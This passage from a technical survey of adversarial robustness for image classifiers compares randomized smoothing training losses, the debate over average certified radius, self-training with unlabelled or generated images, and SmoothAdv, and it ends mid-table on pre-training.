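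Li and colleagues also attacked their classifier, averaging gradients over many noise draws to reduce the effect of randomness on the attack direction. They compared it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss has the same form as the stability loss but uses an adversarial example in place of the noisy copy. Stability training with noise did slightly worse than TRADES against small perturbations and better against large ones. Its accuracy under attack was well above its certified accuracy, and they could not tell whether the certificate was too loose or the attacks were too weak.

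When they set σ to zero, the defence failed, and they concluded that the noise added at test time is essential. They describe this version only as equivalent to a model without added noise, so the test does not clearly separate the effect of noise in training from its effect at test time. The earlier failure of adversarial logit pairing under stronger attacks supports their conclusion, because that method applies a similar penalty to adversarial examples but adds no noise at test time.

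It is less clear whether stability training beats Gaussian augmentation. Li and colleagues say that it generally does and call the improvement in certified accuracy significant, but they show it only as curves. Jeong and Shin (2020) later compared the two methods in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, using a deeper network, Cohen and colleagues' tighter certificate and five values of λ. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, stability training had lower accuracy than augmentation on clean images (60.6% against 65.7%) and lower certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 (41.4% against 42.8%), but higher certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 (23.9% against 22.0%). It had no consistent advantage on two smaller networks either. Li and colleagues used a different network and noise level, so their result may hold in their setting, but it did not carry over to the networks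 in later studies.

### Choosing the noise level

Defenders normally train with the same σ that they use for the vote, so that the network learns from the kind of image it will have to classify. A higher σ raises the largest certifiable radius, about 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies, at the expense of accuracy. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give figures for Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10:

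| σ in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 30 percentage points. The zeros in certified accuracy come from the sampling limit rather than the training. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 barely improves certified accuracy at radius 1.0, because the vote becomes less one-sided, which offsets the benefit of the wider noise.

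The simplest method has also improved since Li and colleagues' experiment. The network with σ = 0.25 certified 66.7% of images at a radius of 0.25, slightly more than their classifier did at 0.14, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher too. The improvement came from a deeper network, four noisy copies of each image during training and a tighter certificate.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average certified radius over a test set rises with σ only up to some point between 0.5 and 1.0. Beyond that point, the noise is so wide that some classes start to lose their region of the image space.

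Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off under attack. More noise hurt when the adversarial changes were small and helped when they were large. They wrote that the noise would ideally grow with the size of the attack, but the defender does not know that size in advance.

### Losses built on the vote

The stability loss contains a demand that smoothing does not need. It trains the network to be right on the clean image itself, although the vote uses only noisy copies. Jeong and Shin blame this for its weak results. Their alternative, consistency regularisation, uses noisy copies throughout:

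average over η of { −ln F_y(x + η) + λ · [ −Σⱼ F̄ⱼ(x) · ln Fⱼ(x + η) ] }

Here F̄(x) is the network's average output over the noisy copies. The first term is the Gaussian augmentation loss. The second is smallest when the network gives the same confident output for every copy. The vote is then unanimous, and the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. Two noisy copies per image were enough in practice, so training took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 hours for plain augmentation.

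Like the stability penalty, the second term contains no label, and giving it too much weight is harmful. In tests on MNIST with λ = 40, training often produced a classifier that had the maximum certified radius on every image but was no more accurate than random guessing.

A more direct approach is to put the certified radius itself into the loss, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) did in *MACER*. Two obstacles stand in the way. The radius depends on a count of votes, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. MACER therefore replaces vote shares with average probabilities, which change smoothly. The second obstacle is the function Φ⁻¹ in the radius formula, whose slope grows without limit as the leading class approaches a probability of 1. MACER stops rewarding an image once its radius is large enough. The loss is

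−ln F̄_y(x) + (λσ/2) · max( γ − ξ, 0 )

with ξ = Φ⁻¹( F̄_y(x) ) − Φ⁻¹( the highest average probability of any other class )

The second term applies only to images that the averaged network classifies correctly. The estimated radius is σξ/2, so the usual setting of γ = 8 stops the reward at a radius of 4σ, just above the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies.

Unlike Salman and colleagues' adversarial training, MACER does not require an attack during training. Zhai and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 training times of 61.6 hours for MACER, 82.9 hours for adversarial training and 1.3 hours for Gaussian augmentation. On ImageNet, MACER took 117.9 hours and adversarial training took 193.1 hours.

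Jeong and Shin compared all these losses on the full CIFAR-10 test set with the same network design and σ = 0.5. Wrong answers count as zero in the average certified radius.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
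| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial training, best settings | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% |

Consistency regularisation with λ = 10 lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 14 points over Gaussian augmentation. Doubling λ lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. On ImageNet at the same σ, the consistency penalty raised the average certified radius from 0.733 to 0.809, but adversarial training reached 0.825.

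Zhai and colleagues had reported an average radius of 0.726 for MACER at this noise level, higher than the 0.691 that Jeong and Shin measured. Jeong and Shin traced the difference to the test set, because the original evaluation used 500 consecutive images and theirs used all 10,000.

### The dispute over average certified radius

Zhai and colleagues adopted the average certified radius because two methods are hard to rank when one certifies more images at small radii and the other certifies more at large radii. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so any two methods can be ranked by a single number. It soon became the usual measure. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that presented a customised model as the state of the art in general-purpose smoothing. Seven of them based the claim on average radius alone and did not show higher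 certified accuracy at every radius.

One objection to using the average certified radius is that a few easy images can dominate it. With σ = 1, raising the share of correct votes on an image from 99% to 99.9% increases its certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the share on another image from zero to 76% adds about the same amount. An image adds nothing if the correct class gets less than half the votes, even if it gets nearly half.

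The average certified radius can be badly misleading. In an invented example with two equally large classes of images, one classifier returns the same class for every image, so it is wrong on half of them. A second gives the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 50 copies per image, the first classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies the second leads by 0.756 to 0.750, and with 200 the first leads again, by 0.913 to 0.909. Beyond that, the first classifier's lead grows with the number of copies, because the radius certified by a unanimous vote keeps increasing, while the radius certified by a 90% vote never exceeds 1.28.

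Real training methods show a milder form of the problem. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image influenced the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network. With Gaussian augmentation, an easy image (one with more than half the votes correct) had 0.45 times as much influence as a difficult one. For CAT-RS, a 2023 method with the best average radius until then, the ratio was 4.28. All the newer methods left more images with almost no correct votes than Gaussian augmentation did. Sun and colleagues warn that a face recogniser trained this way could have an excellent average radius but never learn certain faces.

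One method was built to test whether attention to easy images explains the improvement over Gaussian augmentation, and it focuses almost entirely on those images. It starts with Gaussian augmentation, discards the hard images partway through training, shows the easiest of the rest more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. On CIFAR-10 its average certified radius was higher than that of every competing method, with 0.760 against 0.757 for CAT-RS at σ = 0.5 and 0.844 against 0.815 at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet it achieved between 85% and 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian augmentation.

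The objection defeats the yardstick, but it does not make the newer losses worthless. They really do certify more images at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and a defender facing large changes may accept the cost. The sensible comparison fixes a radius first and then looks for the best method at any σ. On their CIFAR-10 figures, Gaussian augmentation is best on clean images, with 81.3%. At every radius from 0.25 to 2.5, the method that discards hard images comes first, though its lead over CAT-RS is at most about two points and often less than one:

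| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian augmentation | Consistency | MACER | CAT-RS | Discarding hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 81.3% | 75.8% | 78.7% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 35.9% | 34.0% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 18.6% | 19.3% | 20.6% |

No single method leads at every radius on ImageNet. Consistency regularisation comes first at radius 1.0, with 44.0%. SmoothMix, an earlier method from the group behind CAT-RS, comes first at 1.5 with 37.8%, and several other methods are within a percentage point. The comparison, which Sun and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, does not include stability training.

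In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev still treat the network trained without hard images as the state of the art at large radii. At small radii, they consider the state of the art to be systems that clean each noisy copy with a pre-trained denoiser before classifying it.

### A noise level for each image

The methods described so far use a single noise level σ for all images, which is a compromise. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured the certified radius of CIFAR-10 test images at different noise levels and found that the best σ varied widely between images. Their method chooses σ separately for each input.

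Simply picking the σ with the largest radius would break the guarantee. An attacker could alter the image so that the defender picks a different σ, and the certificate for the original noise level does not cover the vote at another. Some earlier methods stored a region around each input and fixed one σ inside it, but their answers then depended on earlier inputs.

Dual Randomized Smoothing protects the choice of noise level σ by smoothing it too. A first smoothed classifier chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with a certified radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change. A second labels the image using noise at that level, with a certified radius R_c. The label is therefore constant within the smaller of the two radii. Each stage is allowed half of the total error probability, so the combined certificate is still wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

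To train the first stage, Sun, Mao and Vechev estimated the radius of each training image at every candidate σ from 100 noisy copies. They turned these radii into target probabilities, so that choosing a σ nearly as good as the best one is penalised only slightly, and added Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty to make the choice of σ stable. Certifying an image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

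The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for systems that all use a pre-trained denoiser. Multiscale (2024) also sets the noise level σ for each image to the largest value at which it can certify the answer.

| System | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
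| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Sun, Mao and Vechev emphasise relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, or about six percentage points each. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their method at every reported radius up to 1.25, even though they fine-tuned their own classifier and left the fixed-noise systems unmodified. However, the fixed system cannot certify anything at radius 1.75.

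Results on ImageNet are similar. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, while the per-image method certifies 60.6% and 48.0%. At radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies nothing, the per-image method reaches 17.0%, but a fixed σ of 1.0 reaches 24.0% and Multiscale 25.2%. Choosing the noise for each image therefore helps mainly when one system has to cover a wide range of attack sizes. A defender who knows the perturbation budget can usually certify more images by fixing σ to suit it.

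## Adversarial training with unlabelled data

Adversarially trained networks are much more accurate under attack on their training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, correctly classified nearly every training image but only 47% of test images. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images, so mostly its robustness failed to generalise. More training images might close the gap, but people have to label them. In 2019, several groups independently found that unlabelled images can provide much of the same benefit.

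Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, give a simple reason to expect this. An attack on an image can succeed because the network already gets the unaltered image wrong, or because the change moves the network's answer. Therefore

error under attack ≤ error on unaltered images + share of images whose answer an attacker can change

Measuring the last term requires no labels because it only compares the network's predictions on unaltered and attacked images. It is also the larger term. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 13% of unaltered images and 54% of attacked ones, so an attacker could change the prediction on at least 41% of the images.

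### A model in which robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied a classification problem simple enough to solve on paper. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. To make an example, toss a fair coin for the label y, then draw

x = y · μ + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry

The list μ is fixed but unknown to the learner, and its squared entries average 1. A natural way to estimate μ is to multiply each labelled example by its label and average the results. If w is this estimate, the sign of the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d classifies a new input x.

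In this setting, one labelled example is enough to keep error on unaltered inputs to at most 1%. Resisting ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε takes many more, and the averaging rule needs a number proportional to ε²√d. No learning method can do more than slightly better than chance against these perturbations with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. The proof of this lower bound uses a single perturbation per class, so the bound holds even if the attacker doesn't know the classifier.

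Carmon and colleagues rescaled the model by setting σ² = √(n₀d), so that ordinary learning takes n₀ labelled examples. They then added unlabelled inputs and used self-training. This method makes a first estimate of μ from the n₀ labelled examples and uses it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled input. The final estimate is the average of each unlabelled input multiplied by its pseudo-label. The table lists what the theorems require, with values for n₀ = 100, d = 100 million and ε = 0.4.

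| Result | Examples | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered inputs at most 1/3 | n₀ labelled | 100 |
| Error under attack at most 0.1%, labelled examples only | 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled | 64,000 |
| Error under attack at most 0.1%, self-training | n₀ labelled and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled | 100 and about 4.6 million |
| No method does much better than guessing | up to ε²√(n₀d) / (8 ln d) labelled | 109 |

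Self-training needs 72 times as many inputs as the supervised rule, but this factor stays fixed as the problem grows. The number of labels stays at n₀.

To see why the attack matters so much, suppose every entry of μ is +1 or −1. The noise σ is then about 316. After 100 labelled examples, each entry of the estimate w contains a signal of size 1 and an error of typical size 32. Over 100 million entries the errors mostly cancel, and the rule classifies 84% of unaltered inputs correctly. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting every entry of x by 0.4 against the sign of the matching entry of w, which moves the weighted sum by about ten times its average distance from zero. With 64,000 labelled examples, the typical error in each entry falls to 1.25, and the same attack moves the sum by only about half its average distance from zero.

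Pseudo-labels can replace true labels because their errors only shrink the signal. If 84% are right and 16% wrong, the average still points along μ, at 68% of its full length, and the noise still averages out as the number of inputs grows.

The upper bounds behind these numbers apply only if ε²√(d/n₀), which is 160 here, exceeds a constant that the proofs leave unspecified, so they may not cover this case. They are also loose. A direct calculation for the same example gives about 21,000 labelled inputs, or 100 labelled and about 45,000 unlabelled ones. Much of the difference in the unlabelled count arises because the proof relies only on right pseudo-labels outnumbering wrong ones by one sixth of the total.

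The lower bound is also weak, because of the logarithm and the factor of 8. It rules out success with 109 labelled examples, hardly more than the 100 needed for ordinary accuracy. At d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it would only rule out success with a single example. The theorems prove that, as d grows, robust accuracy comes to require more labelled examples than ordinary accuracy, and that unlabelled inputs can make up the difference, but they don't establish how many photographs a neural network needs.

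Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem in Schmidt and colleagues' original setting, where one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d are enough.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every input entry is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attack, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any small shift and needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but rounding does not help in this way with colour photographs.

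### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues carried the procedure over to neural networks as robust self-training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Run it on every unlabelled image and keep its answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a loss that rewards robustness.

The first network has to be accurate only on unaltered images, so it needs no robustness of its own. Theirs classified 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The second network minimises

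Σ L(x, y) over labelled images + w · Σ L(x, ŷ) over unlabelled images

where ŷ is the pseudo-label and w sets the weight of the unlabelled set. The loss for one image is

L(x, y) = −ln F_y(x) + β · D(x)

F(x) is again the network's list of class probabilities, and β, which they set to 6, weighs stability against accuracy. The penalty D(x) has two forms:

Adversarial form: D(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( F(x) ‖ F(x + δ) )

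Stability form: D(x) = average over Gaussian noise η of KL( F(x) ‖ F(x + η) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. It equals the cross-entropy penalty of stability training minus the entropy of the clean output. For the earlier picture of a cat, it is 1.01 − 0.80 = 0.21, and it is zero when the two outputs match. The adversarial form approximates the maximum with ten projected gradient steps, which makes the loss the same as in TRADES. The stability form needs only random draws and suits a smoothed classifier.

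The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images gathered from search engines by keyword. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of the other images show none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else, and it distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the rest with 93.8% accuracy. They removed near-copies of the test images and kept the 50,000 images per class on which the classifier was most confident. Some of the resulting 500,000 images were still mislabelled, including many labelled as frogs or deer that showed neither.

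### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarial form did better than the best supervised method on both attacked and unaltered images:

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

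In the last row, the network trained on the extra images without the penalty misclassified every attacked image, so the extra images alone did not make it robust.

TRADES used a slightly larger network, so Carmon and colleagues also trained their own design on labelled images only. With their training settings, its robust accuracy began to fall late in training and ended at 50.8%, a decline that did not occur when they added the unlabelled images. With the TRADES settings, the best intermediate version of the network reached 54.1%, so the extra images improved robust accuracy by about eight percentage points.

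The CIFAR-10 experiment cannot separate the value of the extra images from the cost of imperfect labels, because nobody had labelled the 500,000 pictures. SVHN can, since its 531,000 extra digits come with true labels. Carmon and colleagues hid them, trained with pseudo-labels, and compared the result with training on the true ones:

| SVHN training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.435 |
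|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 90.1% to 94.7% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| With extra images and pseudo-labels | 93.2% to 97.1% | 86.0% | 69.7% |
| With extra images and true labels | 93.6% to 97.5% | 86.4% | 70.0% |

In each row, the lower clean accuracy is the smoothed classifier's and the higher is the adversarially trained network's. The true labels added less than half a point to either measure of robustness. However, this was an easy test for pseudo-labels because the extra digits are simple and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The perturbation budget was also smaller than usual. At 8/255, training gave weak and inconsistent results, and accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps.

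The stability form gave a smaller but certified improvement. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the extra images raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. The cascade of Wong and colleagues, built for the ℓ∞ norm, had reached 63.6% certified accuracy at that budget, but only 64.1% clean accuracy.

In the same experiments, stability training compared much more favourably with Gaussian augmentation than it did in Jeong and Shin's later work. With the network design of Cohen and colleagues, switching from augmentation to stability training lowered clean accuracy by about 3% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13%. Jeong and Shin, who used twice the noise and different training settings, found that the switch slightly lowered certified accuracy at that radius. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on settings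 that neither comparison varied fully.

### Are pseudo-labels needed at all?

If robustness only requires stable answers, the penalty D(x) could be applied directly to unlabelled images, without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues tried this and reached 56.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about one point above TRADES and six below robust self-training. One explanation they offer is that the pseudo-labels come from a network with 96% accuracy, and a robust network never becomes accurate enough for its own answers to replace them. Two popular methods for producing altered copies of the labelled images were no substitute for new images either, with robust accuracies of 47.4% and 51.2%, both below TRADES.

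Uesato and colleagues also compared a loss that penalises unstable predictions on unlabelled images with the ordinary adversarial training loss on pseudo-labels. With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the pseudo-label loss was clearly better, and combining the two was better still. On SVHN, the two losses did about equally well.

Replacing up to 20% of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes had little effect on robust accuracy, and replacing half lowered it by less than ten points. Real mistakes are less random, because a weak classifier repeatedly confuses the same kinds of images. Even so, training with pseudo-labels from a classifier with a 48% error rate gave robust accuracy 6.3 points higher than training without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, each extra percentage point of such errors lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. An image with the wrong label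 can still train a network to give the same answer to nearby images.

### How few labels are enough

Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in each dataset and tested the combined loss against a 20-step attack, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels (4,000 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN) | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Few labels and unlabelled images (32,000 and 60,000) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
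| The same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The unlabelled images gave over 90% of the improvement that true labels would have given. They came from the same hand-picked set as the labelled images, which favours the method. With 32,000 images from Tiny Images instead, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.6%.

Carmon and colleagues kept their 500,000 extra images and removed CIFAR-10 labels instead. With 8,000 labels, both the adversarial and certified forms of robust self-training matched the supervised methods that used all 50,000. With 2,000, the adversarial form was only two points behind. But the classifier that chose the extra images was trained on every CIFAR-10 label, so these results relied on more labels than the 8,000 or 2,000 counted.

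The method breaks down when labels become very scarce, because the first network then makes too many mistakes. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, tested this with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their own method, SNORD, changes each stage of robust self-training:

- A semi-supervised algorithm produces the pseudo-labels. It trains the first network on the unlabelled images too, by asking for the same answer on differently altered copies of a picture.
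- The training target mixes the first network's full list of probabilities with a single class drawn at random from that list, so a doubtful picture doesn't always get the same wrong label.
- The first network continues to learn while the robust one trains, and supplies updated labels as it does.

| Share of CIFAR-10 labels | Uesato and colleagues' method | SNORD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 50 images) | 11.25% | 47.12% |
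| 1% | 27.16% | 49.47% |
| 10% | 46.11% | 49.14% |

The older method with 0.1% of the labels barely beat random guessing (10%). SNORD hardly improved between 0.2% and 10% of the labels, so the number of labels was no longer what limited it on CIFAR-10. Harder datasets need more labels. To reach 90% of the robust accuracy of fully supervised TRADES, SNORD needed less than 0.1% of the labels on CIFAR-10, about 2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 10% on a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images.

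Wu and colleagues also found that adversarial training with pseudo-labels tolerates wrong labels only up to a point. On CIFAR-100, when the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 30% to about 50%, accuracy on unaltered images fell by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. Uesato and colleagues had seen a much gentler decline with ten classes.

### Irrelevant images

Images gathered from the web often show none of the classes of interest. In Carmon and colleagues' version of the Gaussian model, irrelevant inputs are noise that doesn't depend on μ. If a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, self-training needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total as when all of them are relevant. When half are relevant, it needs four times as many inputs in total and twice as many relevant ones, because the relevant inputs also have to outweigh the noise from the irrelevant ones.

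To test this on photographs, they mixed their selected pictures with random ones from Tiny Images, keeping the total at 500,000. With 80% relevant pictures, performance was close to that of the full selection, and with 50%, both forms still improved noticeably. With only random pictures, the adversarial form gained almost nothing. The stability form lost accuracy when 20% or fewer were relevant, so a defender who wants a certificate has to choose the extra data more carefully.

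Uesato and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added more unlabelled pictures, which they selected by keyword and by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, robust accuracy rose from 52.64% with 100,000 extra pictures to 53.35% with 200,000, then fell to 48.99% with 500,000. They attribute the fall to the larger share of unsuitable pictures. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to reject such pictures and did benefit from using 500,000, but about half of their gain came from the first 100,000.

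Network size also mattered. At equal depth, Uesato and colleagues' best result was 53.35%, only 0.8 points above the 52.58% that TRADES scored under the same attack. Their headline figure of 56.30% came from a network three times as deep, which they needed because they found that smaller networks could no longer fit the enlarged training set. Their main comparison includes no equally deep network trained only on labelled images, so it doesn't show how much of the 3.7-point lead over TRADES came from the unlabelled images.

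Later tests with AutoAttack made the 2019 networks' results comparable. Carmon and colleagues' result fell from 62.5% to 59.5% and TRADES's from 55.4% to about 53%, so Carmon and colleagues' lead narrowed only slightly, from seven points to between six and seven. Uesato and colleagues' deepest network scored 56.0%, close to their published figure, because they had already used a strong attack.

### From web images to generated ones

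In 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset because it contained derogatory labels and offensive pictures. Researchers had already begun looking for another source of training images, and they soon started using image generators.

Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained generators on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and added the generated images to adversarial training. CodeSOTA's benchmark page *Adversarial Robustness* lists 66.1% robust accuracy for their network. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. With 50 million generated images, their network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. These figures come from a copy of the RobustBench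 table in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The table also lists 71.07% robust accuracy for a network of a different design by Peng and colleagues, which also used 50 million generated images.

Carmon and colleagues' theorem does not explain these gains, because it assumes fresh inputs from the true distribution, and a generator trained on CIFAR-10 is fitted only to the 50,000 images that the classifier already had. Generated pictures must help in some other way, perhaps by adding plausible examples that lie between the training images, so that the network can no longer memorise how to resist an attack on each training image.

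Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generator. Their best network reached about 74% robust accuracy. Their fitted trends level off near 90%, which suggests that no amount of generated data would give perfect robustness at this budget. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the original class unrecognisable. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the class stays recognisable, but a budget of 8/255 can violate that assumption on such small images.

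The highest robust accuracy among the leaderboard entries that Bunzel collected in 2026 is 75.28%, compared with 59.5% for robust self-training in 2019. Networks also became much larger in that time, so extra data accounts for only part of the rise.

### Does adversarial training make a network robust to noise?

Ford and colleagues showed, using an adversarially trained MNIST network, that a network can resist the worst change within a small budget and still fail on the much larger random changes used in smoothing. Adding adversarial training to a smoothed classifier therefore requires some care in choosing what the attack targets.

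Salman and colleagues aimed it at the vote. Their method, SmoothAdv, looks for a change that lowers the average probability of the correct class over noisy copies:

maximise over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε: −ln( average over η of F_y(x + δ + η) )

Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar attack that takes the logarithm before averaging, but found it ineffective. The order matters because taking the logarithm first gives more weight to the noisy copies on which the network is most wrong. For example, an attacker might compare two possible changes using two noisy copies of each. The first change leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001, and the second with 0.3 and 0.3. Averaging the logarithms gives losses of 4.61 and 1.20, so the attacker would pick the first change, although one of the two copies is still classified correctly with near certainty. Averaging the probabilities first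 gives losses of 0.70 and 1.20, so the attacker would pick the second change, which is more likely to overturn the vote.

For each training image, SmoothAdv proceeds as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
2. Starting from the clean image, take between two and ten gradient steps that raise the loss above, using the same noise vectors at every step and staying within the ℓ2 budget.
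3. Add those noise vectors to the altered image and train the base classifier on the results with the correct label.

The adversarial examples serve only to improve the base classifier. The certificate still comes from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, so a weak attack during training can lower the certified accuracy but cannot make the guarantee false. The table compares the best network at each radius with the best of Cohen and colleagues', which had the same design and Gaussian augmentation:

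| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius | Gaussian augmentation | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Using more noise vectors per image tended to raise certified accuracy, but computation increased in proportion. A larger attack budget during training raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones. Some of their networks also used pre-training or pseudo-labels. The best of all their networks certified 68.2% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, compared with 63.8% for robust self-training in its stability form, and had a clean accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 80.7%.

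Salman and colleagues then checked whether ordinary adversarial training would have done as well. They trained one version on images altered by attacking the base classifier directly, and another on images altered the same way with Gaussian noise added afterwards. They tried four noise levels and four budgets for each and kept the best result at every radius. SmoothAdv certified noticeably more images than either version at all radii.

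All three methods used a single noise vector per image in this comparison, so there was nothing to average, and the order of the logarithm and the average cannot explain the result. SmoothAdv differed from the version with added noise in that its attack accounted for the noise while searching for the change. An attack on the clean image finds the direction in which the network is weakest at that image, but the network may be weakest in a different direction once heavy noise is added.

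## Pre-training on large datasets

Pre-training means training a network on a large collection of data before adapting it to the task at hand. The adaptation, or fine-tuning, continues training on the task's own images, usually for a much shorter time. Like self-training, pre-training lets a classifier learn from extra images, but these don't have to show the classes of interest. In work on robustness, the word covers three different procedures:

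- Adversarial pre-training runs adversarial training on the large dataset and then again on the small one.
- Ordinary or self-supervised pre-training teaches a network general features of images, and fine-tuning on noisy images then prepares it for the smoothed classifier's vote. Self-supervised training needs no labels. In one common form, it hides or damages part of each picture and trains the network to restore it.
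- Denoised smoothing keeps an existing classifier and places a second pre-trained network in front of it to remove the noise.

### Adversarial pre-training

In 2018, Kaiming He and two colleagues questioned whether pre-training was still useful. They found that networks trained from scratch to detect objects in photographs caught up with pre-trained ones if trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the data. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika agreed that pre-training might not improve ordinary accuracy, but found that it greatly improved robustness.

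They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and adversarially trained a network to tell the 1,000 classes apart. Then they continued adversarial training for only five passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Training used ten-step attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the test used twenty steps:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
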